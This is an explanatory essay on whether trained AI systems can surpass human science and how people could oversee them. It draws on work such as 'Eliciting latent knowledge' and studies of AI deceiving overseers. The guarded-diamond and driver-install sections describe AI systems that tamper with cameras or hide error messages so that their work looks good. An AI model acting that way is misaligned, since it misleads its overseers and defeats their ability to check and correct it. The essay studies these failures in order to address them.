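# Can a learned system understand the world better than human science, and how could people oversee it?

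## What it would mean to understand the world better than science does

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on data or reward, not from rules that people wrote. Examples include chatbots and programs that predict the shapes of proteins. Training improves a system's score at some task, but it does not require anyone to understand how the system does the task. Some researchers conclude that such a system could come to understand parts of the world better than human science does, where "human science" means all the ways people work together and with instruments to improve their shared understanding. Others doubt that training produces understanding at all, or hold that people could understand anything a machine could. The dispute matters in practice because somebody has to decide which outputs of these systems to reward, permit or stop, and this overseer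 may know less than the system does.

### How training works

Most learned systems today are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, gives the example of a network that sorts pictures into cats and non-cats. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels goes in as a list of 784 numbers, and a probability for each label comes out. At first the parameters are more or less random and the answers are worthless. The training data are pictures with the right labels, and a formula called the loss turns the network's errors on them into a single number that is higher the worse the errors are. Gradient descent calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it. Each step replaces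 θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the parameters, ∇L(θ) for the slope of the loss with respect to each of them, and η for a small step size. After thousands or millions of steps, the engineers test the network on pictures that weren't used in training, to see whether it has learned a regularity or only memorised the examples.

A trained network can be accurate without resembling the thing that produced its data. Freeborn trained a network of about 700 parameters on an artificial landscape with a central peak and a crater to one side, generated from a short formula of cosines and exponentials. The network went through 262,144 sample points 4,000 times and learned an approximation made of many small flat patches joined at the edges, with no cosines or exponentials. The loss measured only the distance between predicted and true values, so nothing pushed the network towards the formula a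 person would have written down.

Other systems learn to act, and for them the score is a reward, a number that training increases. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard formalism. Each state of the world s has a reward R(s), and a sequence of states has a return G, the sum of its rewards with later ones discounted. Training searches for the policy (the rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected return. Often nobody can write down a formula for the reward. People then compare pairs of outputs, and engineers fit a reward function to their choices. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots.

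A system may predict or act better if it has a world model. The term has no agreed definition, but here it means whatever inside the system represents how its surroundings work and lets it predict them. A world model in this sense can be partial or wrong in places, and it need not use human concepts. According to *Beyond World Models* (2025), the question for language models is whether their internal representations track states of the world and the transitions between them, or only surface correlations.

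### Three senses of "surpass"

The claim that a learned system could surpass human science may mean that the system predicts better than any human theory, finds results before people do, or holds knowledge people could not grasp. Each of these meanings requires different evidence.

Better prediction is the easiest to test, but what it shows depends on what the system is compared with. *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?* (Schwartz, 2022) describes how physicists recognise unstable particles such as top quarks from the debris of their decay. They traditionally look for telltale features, such as signs of a W boson. A neural network that learns from simulated collisions without that guidance does significantly better. It also does better than any small set of readable features that people extract from it afterwards. Schwartz takes this to show a qualitatively different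 way of understanding the data. But the simulations were built from human theory, so the network improved on the physicists' methods of analysis, not on their physics.

A system might discover something before scientists do without the discovery being beyond human understanding. For example, it might propose a hypothesis that no existing research community was likely to think of, but that any competent specialist could follow once it was stated. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) cites a proposal of this kind, an "alien space of science" whose ideas are alien only because people are unlikely to think of them. The paper distinguishes this from the stronger possibility it focuses on, that a language model represents and uses distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Researchers might locate such a representation, measure when it is active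 and see what changes when they alter it, and still be unable to say what it represents.

That stronger possibility, knowledge beyond human grasp, could involve a practical limit or a limit in principle. A practical limit depends on the time and means people have. An explanation a billion steps long, each step easy, is too long for any one person to read, but better notation or help from machines might make it understandable. A limit in principle would remain with any amount of time and help. Schwartz has something like this in mind when he remarks that nobody expects to teach calculus to a cat, and suggests that machines may come to use concepts that we will never understand. Other writers leave open which kind of limit they mean. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) compares future scientific models to chess engines, whose moves even the strongest grandmasters cannot always explain.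 *Quo Vadis?* (2026) raises the possibility that later systems could produce theories that people struggle to evaluate or even comprehend, but does not claim that present systems do so.

Not yet understanding something, or lacking a ready-made concept for it, is compatible with either kind of limit. Russian, as Pierucci and colleagues note, has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue where English has one, but English speakers can still see the difference. They also offer a counting argument for the stronger possibility, that some properties can't be described at all. All finite descriptions can be listed one after another, but the possible properties of an idealised space of internal states can't, so some properties have no description. They grant that whether trained models use any of these properties is an empirical question. But real networks are finite, and a network's own code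 describes, at tedious length, every distinction it draws. Whether anyone could make sense of that description remains an open question.

### What understanding adds to prediction

Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) argue in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* that even if an oracle correctly predicted the outcome of every experiment, scientists would still want to grasp how the predictions come about. They take their test of understanding from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who hold that scientists can understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it. A theory is intelligible to scientists, in a given context, if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. By this standard, finding the best battery material ever would be a discovery, but it would not count as scientific understanding unless chemists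 could apply the principle behind the material to other cases without a computer. In 2022 Krenn and colleagues judged that AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, had likewise produced discoveries without understanding.

Many philosophers tie understanding to grasping how things depend on one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of a mechanic who can make sense of an unfamiliar engine and predict how changing one part will affect the rest. Knowing a cause may not be enough to answer such what-if questions. Someone can know that litmus paper turned red because it touched acid without knowing why acid has that effect. In *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, Strevens (2024) argues that even having a correct explanation is not enough for understanding unless one also grasps it. He takes grasping to be roughly an ability to recognise instances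 of the properties the explanation mentions. Kareem Khalifa, by contrast, thinks understanding amounts to knowing a correct explanation and involves only the ordinary abilities to test and compare hypotheses.

*Beyond World Models* uses an example from Douglas Hofstadter to show the gap between predicting a system and understanding it. A long chain of dominoes works as a computer that tests whether 641 is prime, and one domino never falls. A model that tracks every domino and its neighbours predicts this perfectly but contains no notion of a prime number. Yet "because 641 is prime" is surely the better explanation of why that domino stays standing.

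Freeborn proposes a deliberately thin account of understanding that makes no reference to human readers. A system understands some property of its target if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities, is stably connected to the target and supports reliable prediction. He thinks that current networks often meet this standard, but in a "fractured" form, with many locally reliable fragments instead of a few general principles. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) makes a related distinction between ability-based accounts, which are about a system's performance, and model-based accounts, which are about what is inside it. A machine can qualify as understanding on an ability-based account without qualifying on a model-based one.

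Much of the dispute depends on which account of understanding one accepts, so two people can agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it has surpassed science. On Freeborn's account, there is a strong case that a network understands its subject better than science does if it outperforms every human theory by using a compact internal model. De Regt and Dieks treat intelligibility as always relative to someone, so on their account a predictor that no scientist can interpret adds nothing to scientific understanding, however often it is right.

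### The guarded diamond

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) give a concrete example in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the AI safety research organisation Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and actuators, while people watch the room by camera. The AI contains a predictor, which takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show next. A search procedure tries many such sequences and picks one whose predicted video people would judge to be good.

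Some of these plans are simple enough to follow, but others are so complicated that people can judge them only by the video. A plan that stops the thief looks good on video, but so does one that leaves a fake on the pedestal or feeds the camera a false picture. To forecast what the camera would show in the latter cases, the predictor must somehow have represented the tampering. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge, meaning knowledge of facts that the overseer cannot observe directly. They don't formally define "knows". Their main informal criterion is that some feature of the system's computation reliably correlates with the fact, and that this correlation helps explain the system's low loss. More cameras would help for a while, but they would rather not rely on them, because a clever enough plan could fool every camera and because it seems bad to need ever more sensors to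 protect against one's own security system.

To make definite what each side knows, the report pictures both the human and the predictor as Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram in which each node is a variable and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Every node carries the probabilities of its values given the values of the nodes that point to it, and together these fix the probability of every combination. Take a net with three nodes: theft, tampering, and a diamond on the screen. Then

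P(theft, tampering, screen) = P(theft) × P(tampering | theft) × P(screen | theft, tampering).

Suppose that thieves succeed on one night in ten, that one successful thief in ten tampers with the camera, and that the screen otherwise shows the truth. A diamond appears on the screen with probability 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91, and when it does, the chance that the real diamond is gone is 0.01/0.91, or about 1 per cent. A watcher with this net reasonably feels safe. The predictor's net also has nodes for the action sequence and perhaps for the voltage on a particular wire, and given their values, tampering on this particular night may be close to certain. Both nets predict the same picture on the screen, but they give different probabilities that the diamond is gone.

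The human's and the predictor's nodes may also differ. A human may have one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack", while the predictor has a node for what occupies each point in space. Translation is easy in that case. It is harder if the predictor's ontology, the set of things and properties it uses to represent the world, has no parts that clearly correspond to human concepts. Christiano and colleagues concede that no real system is a tidy Bayes net, but they argue that a method for getting honest answers should at least work in this simple case, and that a messier predictor is unlikely to make the job easier.

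Bayes nets also make the difference between prediction and understanding clearer, because their arrows don't have to point from cause to effect. A net with an arrow from a falling barometer to a storm can forecast storms from the barometer just as well as a net in which low air pressure causes both. But only the second net correctly implies that pushing the barometer's needle down by hand won't make a storm more likely.

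### What an overseer can reward

Ideally, people could simply ask the AI whether the diamond is still there. Training might produce a direct translator, a part that reports what the predictor represents as true, or a human simulator, a part that reports what a human would conclude from the video. The two may give identical answers on questions that people can check.

The problem starts with the reward. Lang and colleagues model a person who sees only observations O(s) of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and rates each sequence of events by G_obs, its expected return under that belief. Two sequences that produce the same observations, like the real diamond and the perfect fake in the vault, have the same G_obs, whatever their true returns. The person is equally likely to choose either one, and collecting more comparisons does not help.

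The problem is worse when hiding a failure makes a system look better than showing it. In an example from the same paper, a software assistant installs graphics drivers and can hide error messages from the user. A user who takes a clean log as a sign of success rates a hidden failure above a visible one, so training favours the assistant that hides it. Lang and colleagues prove a general version for deterministic observations: a policy that is best by G_obs, but not by the true return, must inflate its apparent performance, give up some true return to make a good impression, or both. However, an ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the system chose its actions would rate it correctly, and a training method that accounts for the person's restricted view can sometimes recover the true return.

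A log file that the overseer cannot see is enough for the proof, which does not require the system to know more than its overseer. Superior knowledge extends the problem to cases where the overseer can see everything. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack that uses physical principles people do not understand to corrupt the memory of the vault's camera under conditions that look innocuous. An overseer with the complete list of actions could still see no difference between that plan and a harmless one. The fact that matters to the overseer, that the diamond is gone, is easy to understand, but a merely practical limit on what people know about transistors would be enough to make them reward the theft.

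## The case that training is not limited by what people can understand

The guarded diamond is a useful warning only if learned systems can come to know things that their overseers don't. The main argument that they can has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training responds only to the reward, or to the loss.
2. Wherever the task calls for a world model, a better one earns more reward.
3. Nothing confines the useful world models to those that people can grasp.
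4. So training can produce a system that understands its subject better than people do.

The update rule of gradient descent supports premise 1. It replaces the parameters θ with θ − η∇L(θ), and has no term for whether a person could follow what the new parameters compute. People still shape the result by choosing the data, designing the network and writing the loss. They could also add a penalty for models that are hard to read, but they would first need a formula for "hard to read", and the penalty would then be one more part of the loss.

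The conclusion is only about what training can do, and even that requires an assumption missing from the list. Gradient descent might not find a better world model even if that model would get more reward. The argument therefore also requires that a series of small improvements leads to the better model, and that there is enough data and computing power to reach it.

### A pattern without a name

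Suppose that an event happens 90 per cent of the time when some pattern is present and 50 per cent of the time when it is absent, and that the pattern is present half the time. The event then happens 70 per cent of the time overall. We can score forecasts by log loss, which is −ln p, where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A science that has missed the pattern can do no better than forecast 70 per cent every time, and its average loss is

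−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.611.

A system that uses the pattern forecasts 90 per cent when the pattern is present and 50 per cent when it is absent. Its average loss is 0.325 in the first case and 0.693 in the second, or 0.509 overall.

Gradient descent moves from the first forecaster towards the second. Let the forecast be σ(a + bx), where x is 1 if the pattern is present and 0 if not, and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. With a = 0.85 and b = 0, the forecast is always 70 per cent, as in the science that missed the pattern. The slope of the loss with respect to b is the average of x times the difference between forecast and outcome, or 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.9) = −0.1. Because the slope is negative, the update increases b, and training continues until the forecasts match the true frequencies at about a = 0 and b = 2.2. The calculation is the same whether the pattern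 is "the air is damp" or a weighted sum of forty thousand sensor readings that no language has a word for.

The example assumes that the network already computes x. If x were a scrambled combination of inputs, and no part of it helped with the forecast by itself, the slope would be almost flat and gradient descent could miss the pattern. A lower loss also doesn't prove that the system understands the event, since the pattern might be only a sign of the cause, like the falling barometer.

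### Gradient descent against science

Christiano and colleagues give a version of the argument that depends on the resources required. They do their research as a game in which a "builder" proposes a way to train an honest reporter and a "breaker" looks for a case in which it would fail. In one proposal, the builder uses AI assistants to improve people's understanding by speeding up "doing science", which here includes learning from books as well as experiments. Someone with this better understanding would then operate the vault and record what really happened. A reporter that imitated ordinary human judgement would get some of these cases wrong, so training would favour an honest one.

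The breaker answers with a counterexample called "gradient descent is more efficient than science". Gradient descent produced the predictor's model because that model explained the data well. The improved human model came from a series of changes that people understood. These processes are very different, and there is no particular reason to expect them to acquire the same knowledge with the same effort. Each may be the more efficient way to learn some things. An assistant able to teach people everything the predictor has learned might therefore take far more computing power to train than the predictor did.

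Christiano and colleagues draw their intuition from protein folding. They find it very plausible that a more powerful successor to AlphaFold would cost significantly less to train than a model that can explain, in steps a person can follow, why a particular protein folds as it does. They imagine a future in which the best way to understand biology is to train large networks on biological data, and people may know nothing about the networks except that they predict well.

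The extra computing power matters because they require a method for getting honest answers to need only a little more than training the same system without it. Ideally, the extra amount should also grow more slowly than the amount the system itself needs. Otherwise developers would have an economic incentive to skip the method. With so little extra computing power, people's understanding might never catch up with the predictor's. Training could then produce a reporter that reasons as well as it can within the best picture of the world that people were able to reach under that limit. Its answers in training would all look right to people, but it would not report a theft that relied on physics outside that picture.

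Christiano and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the counterexample may be only superficially plausible. A good argument that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can learn would undermine it. They don't see how such an argument would go, or how it would refute a breaker who answers "no" whenever someone asks whether people could learn a given fact in a given way. This puts the burden of proof on the optimist, which makes sense in research that looks for methods that work in the worst case. But the counterexample is weak evidence about actual systems, because it rests on an intuition about proteins and no measurement of the resources required. A rebuttal would presumably also have to show that people could learn the same things with the resources available, not just eventually.

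Another footnote raises the possibility of counting gradient descent as part of science. Instead of improving their own account of a phenomenon, scientists would then replace it entirely with a trained network. Under that definition, science easily keeps up with machine learning, but it does so by no longer requiring scientists to understand their theories.

### What does limit a learned system

Data limit training because no system can learn a pattern that leaves no trace in what it observes. In the forecasting example, no amount of training gets below 0.509 without another source of information. Computing power limits the size of the network and the number of training steps.

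What a system learns also depends on its task. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) suggests that different rewards in different environments lead to different forms of intelligence, such as echolocation in bats and tool use in chimpanzees. A network that sorts pictures of cats is not rewarded for knowing how a cat digests its food, and premise 2 gives no reason to expect it to learn this.

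The source of the reward is perhaps the limit that matters most when comparing a learned system with human science. The reward can depend on how well the system matches what people have written or done, on what people think of its work, or on what happens in the world.

### Imitation of human text

Language models begin by learning to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text that people wrote. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues that this task can require more intelligence than even the smartest person writing on the internet has. One of his examples is a list that gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes themselves. Someone writing the list can start with 53 and 61 and multiply them, but a model predicting it from left to right sees 3,233 first and has to find the factors, which is harder. Similarly, someone recording experimental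 results in a table only has to copy down what they saw, while the model has to predict the results.

The discussion under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* narrowed the claim considerably. One reader pointed out that a perfect predictor would also have to factor the enormous numbers that protect encrypted messages. He saw no reason to think that a network with a realistic size and amount of data would come close to that. Another disputed the post's conclusion that predicting text is harder than being a human. He argued that human brains predict too, and that predicting the signals from one's own eyes perfectly would be no easier than predicting the internet perfectly. Yudkowsky agreed about perfect performance, but said he had meant only to rebut the inference that a system trained to imitate human text can't become smarter than the text.

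A critic objected that the best possible score on a loss function reveals very little about what a system will learn. A defender replied that what matters is the slope at roughly human ability, where better prediction still lowers the loss. This seems right, and it is the same point as the negative slope in the forecasting example. It rules out a ceiling at human level but doesn't show how far above that level any given model will get.

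Even if a model learned more than the people who wrote its training text, text prediction alone would not reward it for showing the extra knowledge. If a passage's likely author would get a fact wrong, the best continuation contains the error too. Such knowledge is latent in the sense of the vault example.

### Chess players and their imitators

Models trained to imitate people can sometimes outperform them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks of 50 million parameters to predict the next character in transcripts of human games from the chess site Lichess. The networks were never given a board or the rules, and each was trained only on games by players rated up to a set limit. The networks with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, measured in games against the chess engine Stockfish. A third, with a limit of 1500, did no better than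 the players it imitated.

The improvement came from how the networks chose their moves. A network that fits the data perfectly reproduces the average of the players' choices. If there are k players, and player i makes move y in position x with probability fᵢ(y|x), the network learns

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y|x).

The expected reward of this mixture is the average of the players' rewards, so it can't be higher than the best player's. But engineers can lower the "temperature", a setting that determines how often a model picks an option other than its most likely one. Suppose that in some position every player finds the best move 40 per cent of the time and otherwise makes one of six mistakes, each 10 per cent of the time. A network that copies these frequencies also finds the best move 40 per cent of the time. At a temperature close to zero, it plays the best move practically every time, because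 the effect is the same as taking a vote among the players. If half the players' moves were instead the same blunder, the network would make that blunder practically every time.

The network trained on the weakest players matched Stockfish's first choice in 22.6 per cent of positions at the normal temperature and 29.6 per cent at a temperature near zero. Most of the benefit of the lower temperature came from a few positions where a mistake would have been serious. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third network failed to improve because stronger players' errors are less varied. In their view, a player rated 1000 plays something like an error-prone player rated 1500, but the same doesn't hold between players rated 1500 and 2000. Their measurements support this explanation but cover only positions that came up often enough to compare, mostly openings and endgames. They also warn against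 taking the result as evidence that a model can find solutions that no human expert could devise.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe two other ways a model can surpass the people it imitates. They invented facts about fictional people and places, gave simulated experts a mixture of true and false beliefs about them, and trained a small language model, GPT-2, on what the experts wrote. When the experts' errors were independent, the model in effect took a majority vote. With 100 experts who each had only 20 per cent of the facts right, it answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly. Real people often share misconceptions, but in a second set-up the model could still do better than every expert if there were enough of them and they wrote mostly about what they knew, as when lawyers comment on law more often than other people do.

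The third way, which Abreu and colleagues call skill generalization, comes closest to discovery. For example, one expert may know that a woman works for a certain company, and another may know which city the company is in, while no one knows which city she works in. A model that has learned to combine facts could name the city, even though none of the experts it learned from could. Abreu and colleagues argue that this can happen when combining facts is a simpler solution than memorising every answer. Much research combines things that different people already know, so this skill could take a model well ahead of existing science. But anyone who saw the two facts side by side would understand the answer. If such knowledge ever exceeded what people could grasp, it would be because it involved too many steps, which is a practical limit.

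### Learning without human examples

A system that doesn't learn from people can't inherit their mistakes. The best-known early case is AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that taught itself the board game Go. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, gave it the rules but no human games. Its network takes a position and produces a probability p for each possible move and an estimate v of who will win. Before each move the program explores possible continuations from the position, 1,600 simulations in all, and arrives at improved move probabilities π. It plays against itself in this way until the game ends with a result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Gradient descent then lowers the loss

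l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The first part of the training loss penalises wrong forecasts of the winner. The second penalises differences between the network's move probabilities and the improved ones from the search. The third keeps the parameters small to limit overfitting to the training games, not to make the network readable. After each round, the better network strengthens the search, which then provides better targets for the network.

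After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger network trained for 40 days won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, a program that had used human games in its training and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

In the same paper, Silver and colleagues isolated the effect of imitation by training a second network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted these moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within 24 hours. Some of what human experts do is evidently not worth copying when the only goal is to win. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences, then shifted toward variations that professionals hadn't known. It also learned "ladders" late, although these long capturing sequences are among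 the first things human beginners learn.

This shows that training can exceed the best human performance without human examples. It is weaker evidence that training can go beyond what people can understand. Players could study the new corner sequences, and *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) reports that the strategies of the program's successor, AlphaZero, changed how people play chess and Go. People had not known those strategies before, but they could grasp the ones that influenced their play. Much of the program's strength also came from search. Without search, the network's rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055, slightly below that of the first AlphaGo. Go is also a very favourable case, since the program could simulate the game exactly and always determine who had won.

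### Reward from ratings and reward from outcomes

Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, want to extend this kind of learning to the real world. They distinguish what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates a proposed action before anyone has seen its consequences, from grounded rewards, which measure the consequences. For example, an expert might judge a cake recipe by reading it, while a grounded reward would depend on whether people liked the cake. A system that designs materials could be rewarded based on their measured strength, and one that works on global warming could be rewarded based on the level of carbon dioxide.

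Silver and Sutton argue that prejudgement, in which people rate a system's proposals before seeing the results, usually sets an "impenetrable ceiling", because the system can't discover strategies better than the raters can appreciate. If a chemist dismisses a promising compound, a system that proposes it loses reward, and training makes such proposals rarer. Silver and Sutton see the same danger in imitation. A system trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People moved on from each way of thinking by testing it against the world, which a system confined to human answers couldn't do.

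Human understanding limits what training rewards a system for doing, but the system may still learn more than people understand. The vault's predictor learns from camera footage rather than human ratings, so the system can model the vault better than any person can and still choose only plans that look good to people.

Mathematics offers some evidence that learning from outcomes can take a system further than learning from examples. DeepMind's AlphaProof started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people, then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks each step. It later became the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But a proof checker, like a game of Go, gives a quick and exact result. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier systems of this kind never progressed from closed problems to open-ended ones with many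 vaguely defined rewards. They expect today's agents to do so because they can use computers and run experiments, but both researchers have long been committed to the method.

Silver and Sutton are also more pessimistic than Yudkowsky about human text. They think imitation alone probably cannot produce superhuman intelligence across many important subjects, and *The Shape of the Ask*, an essay about their proposal, notes that Silver repeated this view in an April 2026 interview. The two positions are largely compatible. Yudkowsky argues that the training task rewards better prediction well past human level, while Silver and Sutton argue that the data contain only the observations people happened to make and write down. A model might extract more from those observations than any scientist has, but it couldn't learn the result of an experiment nobody ran unless the existing data already implied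 it. In practice, developers now often combine the approaches by training language models first on human text and then on problems with checkable answers.

Rewarding a system for outcomes removes a limit set by human understanding, but it also removes a human check on what the system does. Silver and Sutton propose a two-layer reward to address this. A network would combine measurements such as heart rate and hours of sleep into a reward for the user's goal, like getting fitter, and would adjust how it combines them over time based on the user's satisfaction. This works if users notice when something has gone wrong, but a user who is fooled, like the vault owner looking at a perfect fake on the pedestal, would still report being satisfied.

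## The analogy with natural selection, which never selected for physics

Natural selection is a precedent for producing understanding without rewarding it. It makes inherited traits more common when the individuals who carry them leave more offspring. It responds only to reproduction, much as gradient descent responds only to the loss. An aptitude for quantum mechanics didn't help Stone Age people have more children, yet people with roughly the same brains discovered quantum mechanics in the 1920s.

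The physicist Lawrence Krauss, in Big Think's *We Didn't Evolve to Do Physics*, says modern physics seems so strange because human brains didn't evolve to do it. Natural selection favoured ancestors who escaped predators, so their descendants find relativity somewhat hard to grasp. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, is more impressed by what those brains can do. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, he told LeCun, a fellow AI researcher, that it was amazing that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the 747.

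People draw conflicting conclusions from the same history. Some conclude that optimising for one thing can produce ability at quite different things. Some add that human skill at physics, being a by-product, is probably well below the maximum, so a process that rewards prediction directly could go further. Others draw the opposite lesson: selection ran for billions of years without producing any physics, which then came within a few centuries from culture, instruments and what people learned during their lives. On that reading, reward alone does not yield science. (Much of the literature uses the analogy to argue about what goals an AI would have, which is a separate question.)

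### How an unused ability can evolve

In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Alan Robertson and George Price independently worked out how selection changes the average of a trait from one generation to the next. In simplified form,

Δx̄ = Cov(x, w),

where x is the inherited part of the trait, w is relative fitness (an individual's number of offspring compared with the average), and the covariance measures how far the two vary together. The trait doesn't have to cause anyone to have more children. It only has to accompany something that does.

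Suppose that skill at reasoning about tools, tracks and neighbours helps people raise children, and that selection increases it by 0.01 standard deviations per generation. Suppose also that this skill has a genetic correlation of 0.6 with an unused but equally heritable aptitude for physics. After 200 generations, the skill has risen by 2 standard deviations and the aptitude by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, although nobody has done physics. Equally strong selection on the aptitude itself would have raised it by 2. These numbers are made up, but they show how a by-product of selection can be considerable and still smaller than what direct selection would produce.

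### From one target to general ability

In *Four Background Claims* (2015), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, Nate Soares uses the human case to argue that general intelligence exists. He attributes to Robin Hanson versions of the opposing view, that people have only a collection of special-purpose modules. Soares finds this view implausible because people so readily master domains "utterly foreign to our ancestors". He does not say that optimising for one thing tends to produce ability at others. He does argue that because the genus *Homo* split from its relatives only 2.8 million years ago, whatever sets people apart can't be extremely complicated, and engineers may be able to build it.

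In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares comes closer to the stronger inference. He guesses that some AI will eventually generalise well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without explicit training on the tasks it does most skilfully. He points out that humans reached the Moon without many generations of natural selection for rocket engineering.

Whether a learned system could do something similar depends on how it gets its abilities. Some AI researchers distinguish a task-based approach, in which developers train a system for each task it will perform, from a generalisation-based approach, in which a system learns some tasks and then handles new ones with little or no further training. Programs for Go and StarCraft are mostly task-based. The language model GPT-2 was an early example of the generalisation-based approach, because it learned to predict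 the next word and then did well on many other language tasks. The two approaches differ only in degree, since even a Go program that trains against itself has to cope with opponents who play differently.

Task-based training may go a long way where data are plentiful. It is less promising for running a company, because the decisions depend on so much context that nobody could collect or simulate the billions of examples such training can require. Frontier physics is similar. Human physicists clearly rely on generalising, since evolution and childhood prepared them mostly for other things. But their case shows only that such transfer is possible, because selection also produced millions of species that never came close to doing physics. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, credit chimpanzees with making tools and improving them step by step, but find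 no evidence that any nonhuman animal does science.

Selection may also have favoured general learners because so little information could pass through the genome, a limit that doesn't apply to gradient descent. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published online in 2025 to accompany their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares how much the two processes can store. The human genome has about 3 billion DNA letters, or 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Everything that selection built into the brain had to be encoded there, at a handful of bits per generation. Gradient descent calculates a separate adjustment for each of billions or trillions of parameters with every new batch of text. The 405 billion parameters of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, about a thousand times as much as the genome.

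A genome can't hold a large store of answers, so a brain that learns is more efficient. A large network, however, can lower its loss by storing a huge number of specific patterns, which leaves less pressure towards general reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that the language models of 2024 mostly worked this way, with some deeper structure as well. For each token it produces, Llama performs at most about 500 operations in sequence, roughly four in each of its 126 layers. To reason for longer, it has to write out intermediate results and build on them. This resembles the "fractured" understanding that Freeborn attributes to networks.

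Yudkowsky and Soares call their account a wild guess. They already found the models of August 2025 less shallow than earlier ones, after developers had begun training models to reason at length in writing. They also mention an advantage of natural selection unrelated to storage. Selection can change how an organism builds its brain, whereas gradient descent only adjusts numbers within a design that engineers have fixed, so selection may sometimes find deeper tricks. Gradient descent could still produce general ability, but these differences make the human case a poor guide to how readily it will.

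### Why a by-product is unlikely to be the maximum

Soares also doubts that people are already close to the highest intelligence that physics allows. In his view, evolution is no more likely to have produced the best possible reasoner than the fastest possible flier, and aeroplanes already outpace birds. He thinks a computer could in principle simulate a human brain at thousands of times its normal speed, and that engineers could build reasoners that use the same computing power more effectively than people do.

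The comparison with birds is weaker than it looks, because it doesn't show whether a learned system could surpass humans at physics by reasoning better or only by having more resources. Natural selection acted on flight for a very long time, and aeroplanes still went faster than birds because engineers had fuel and materials that birds don't. Selection never acted on the ability to do physics, so the case that human ability can be surpassed there is, if anything, stronger.

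Paul Christiano, one of the three researchers who devised the guarded diamond, has made a more detailed argument, which Richard Ngo quotes at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. A chimpanzee's reproductive success depends very little on technology, science or the ability to accumulate culture. Selection also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing knowledge to the next generation, and it can't favour skills because they would be useful later. So it wouldn't be surprising if quite simple changes made chimpanzees much better at these things. Developers, by contrast, keep optimising AI systems for usefulness, and science is useful. Christiano was arguing that AI progress would be gradual, but the same reasoning suggests that optimising for science could produce improvements that natural selection didn't.

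Ngo doubts that other species lack advanced culture simply because selection didn't directly favour it. Culture may be of little use to a species until its other abilities are good enough. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill reaches 1/(1 − p) people on average, including its inventor. That is 10 people at 90 per cent accuracy and 20 at 95 per cent. A small improvement in memory or attention could therefore suddenly make culture worthwhile, with no change in what selection favours. As very rough estimates, he gives a 45 per cent chance that the main reason is the lack of direct selection, and 40 per cent that it is culture's limited usefulness to those species.

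He also questions the word "directly", because developers may not know which abilities to reward or may be unable to express them as a score. They might then optimise for whatever demanding tasks are easiest to measure and hope that the skills transfer, as they did with GPT-3. This describes training on text well, since such training rewards a model for matching a physics paper and only indirectly for predicting nature. The grounded rewards that Silver and Sutton propose would be a much better example of the direct selection that the argument depends on.

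### Is general reasoning a threshold?

A critic could accept that natural selection never selected for physics and still argue that human reasoning leaves little room for improvement. Perhaps a species either has general reasoning or lacks it, and those that have it can improve only in speed and memory. François Chollet, who designed the ARC test of abstract reasoning, holds a similar view. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes him as calling intelligence a "conversion ratio", meaning how efficiently a system turns experience into models that work in new situations. Such a ratio has an upper bound, just as a ball can only get so round. According to Towell, Chollet thinks that human intelligence is close to this bound, and that external tools can give people most of a machine's advantages in speed, working memory and recall.

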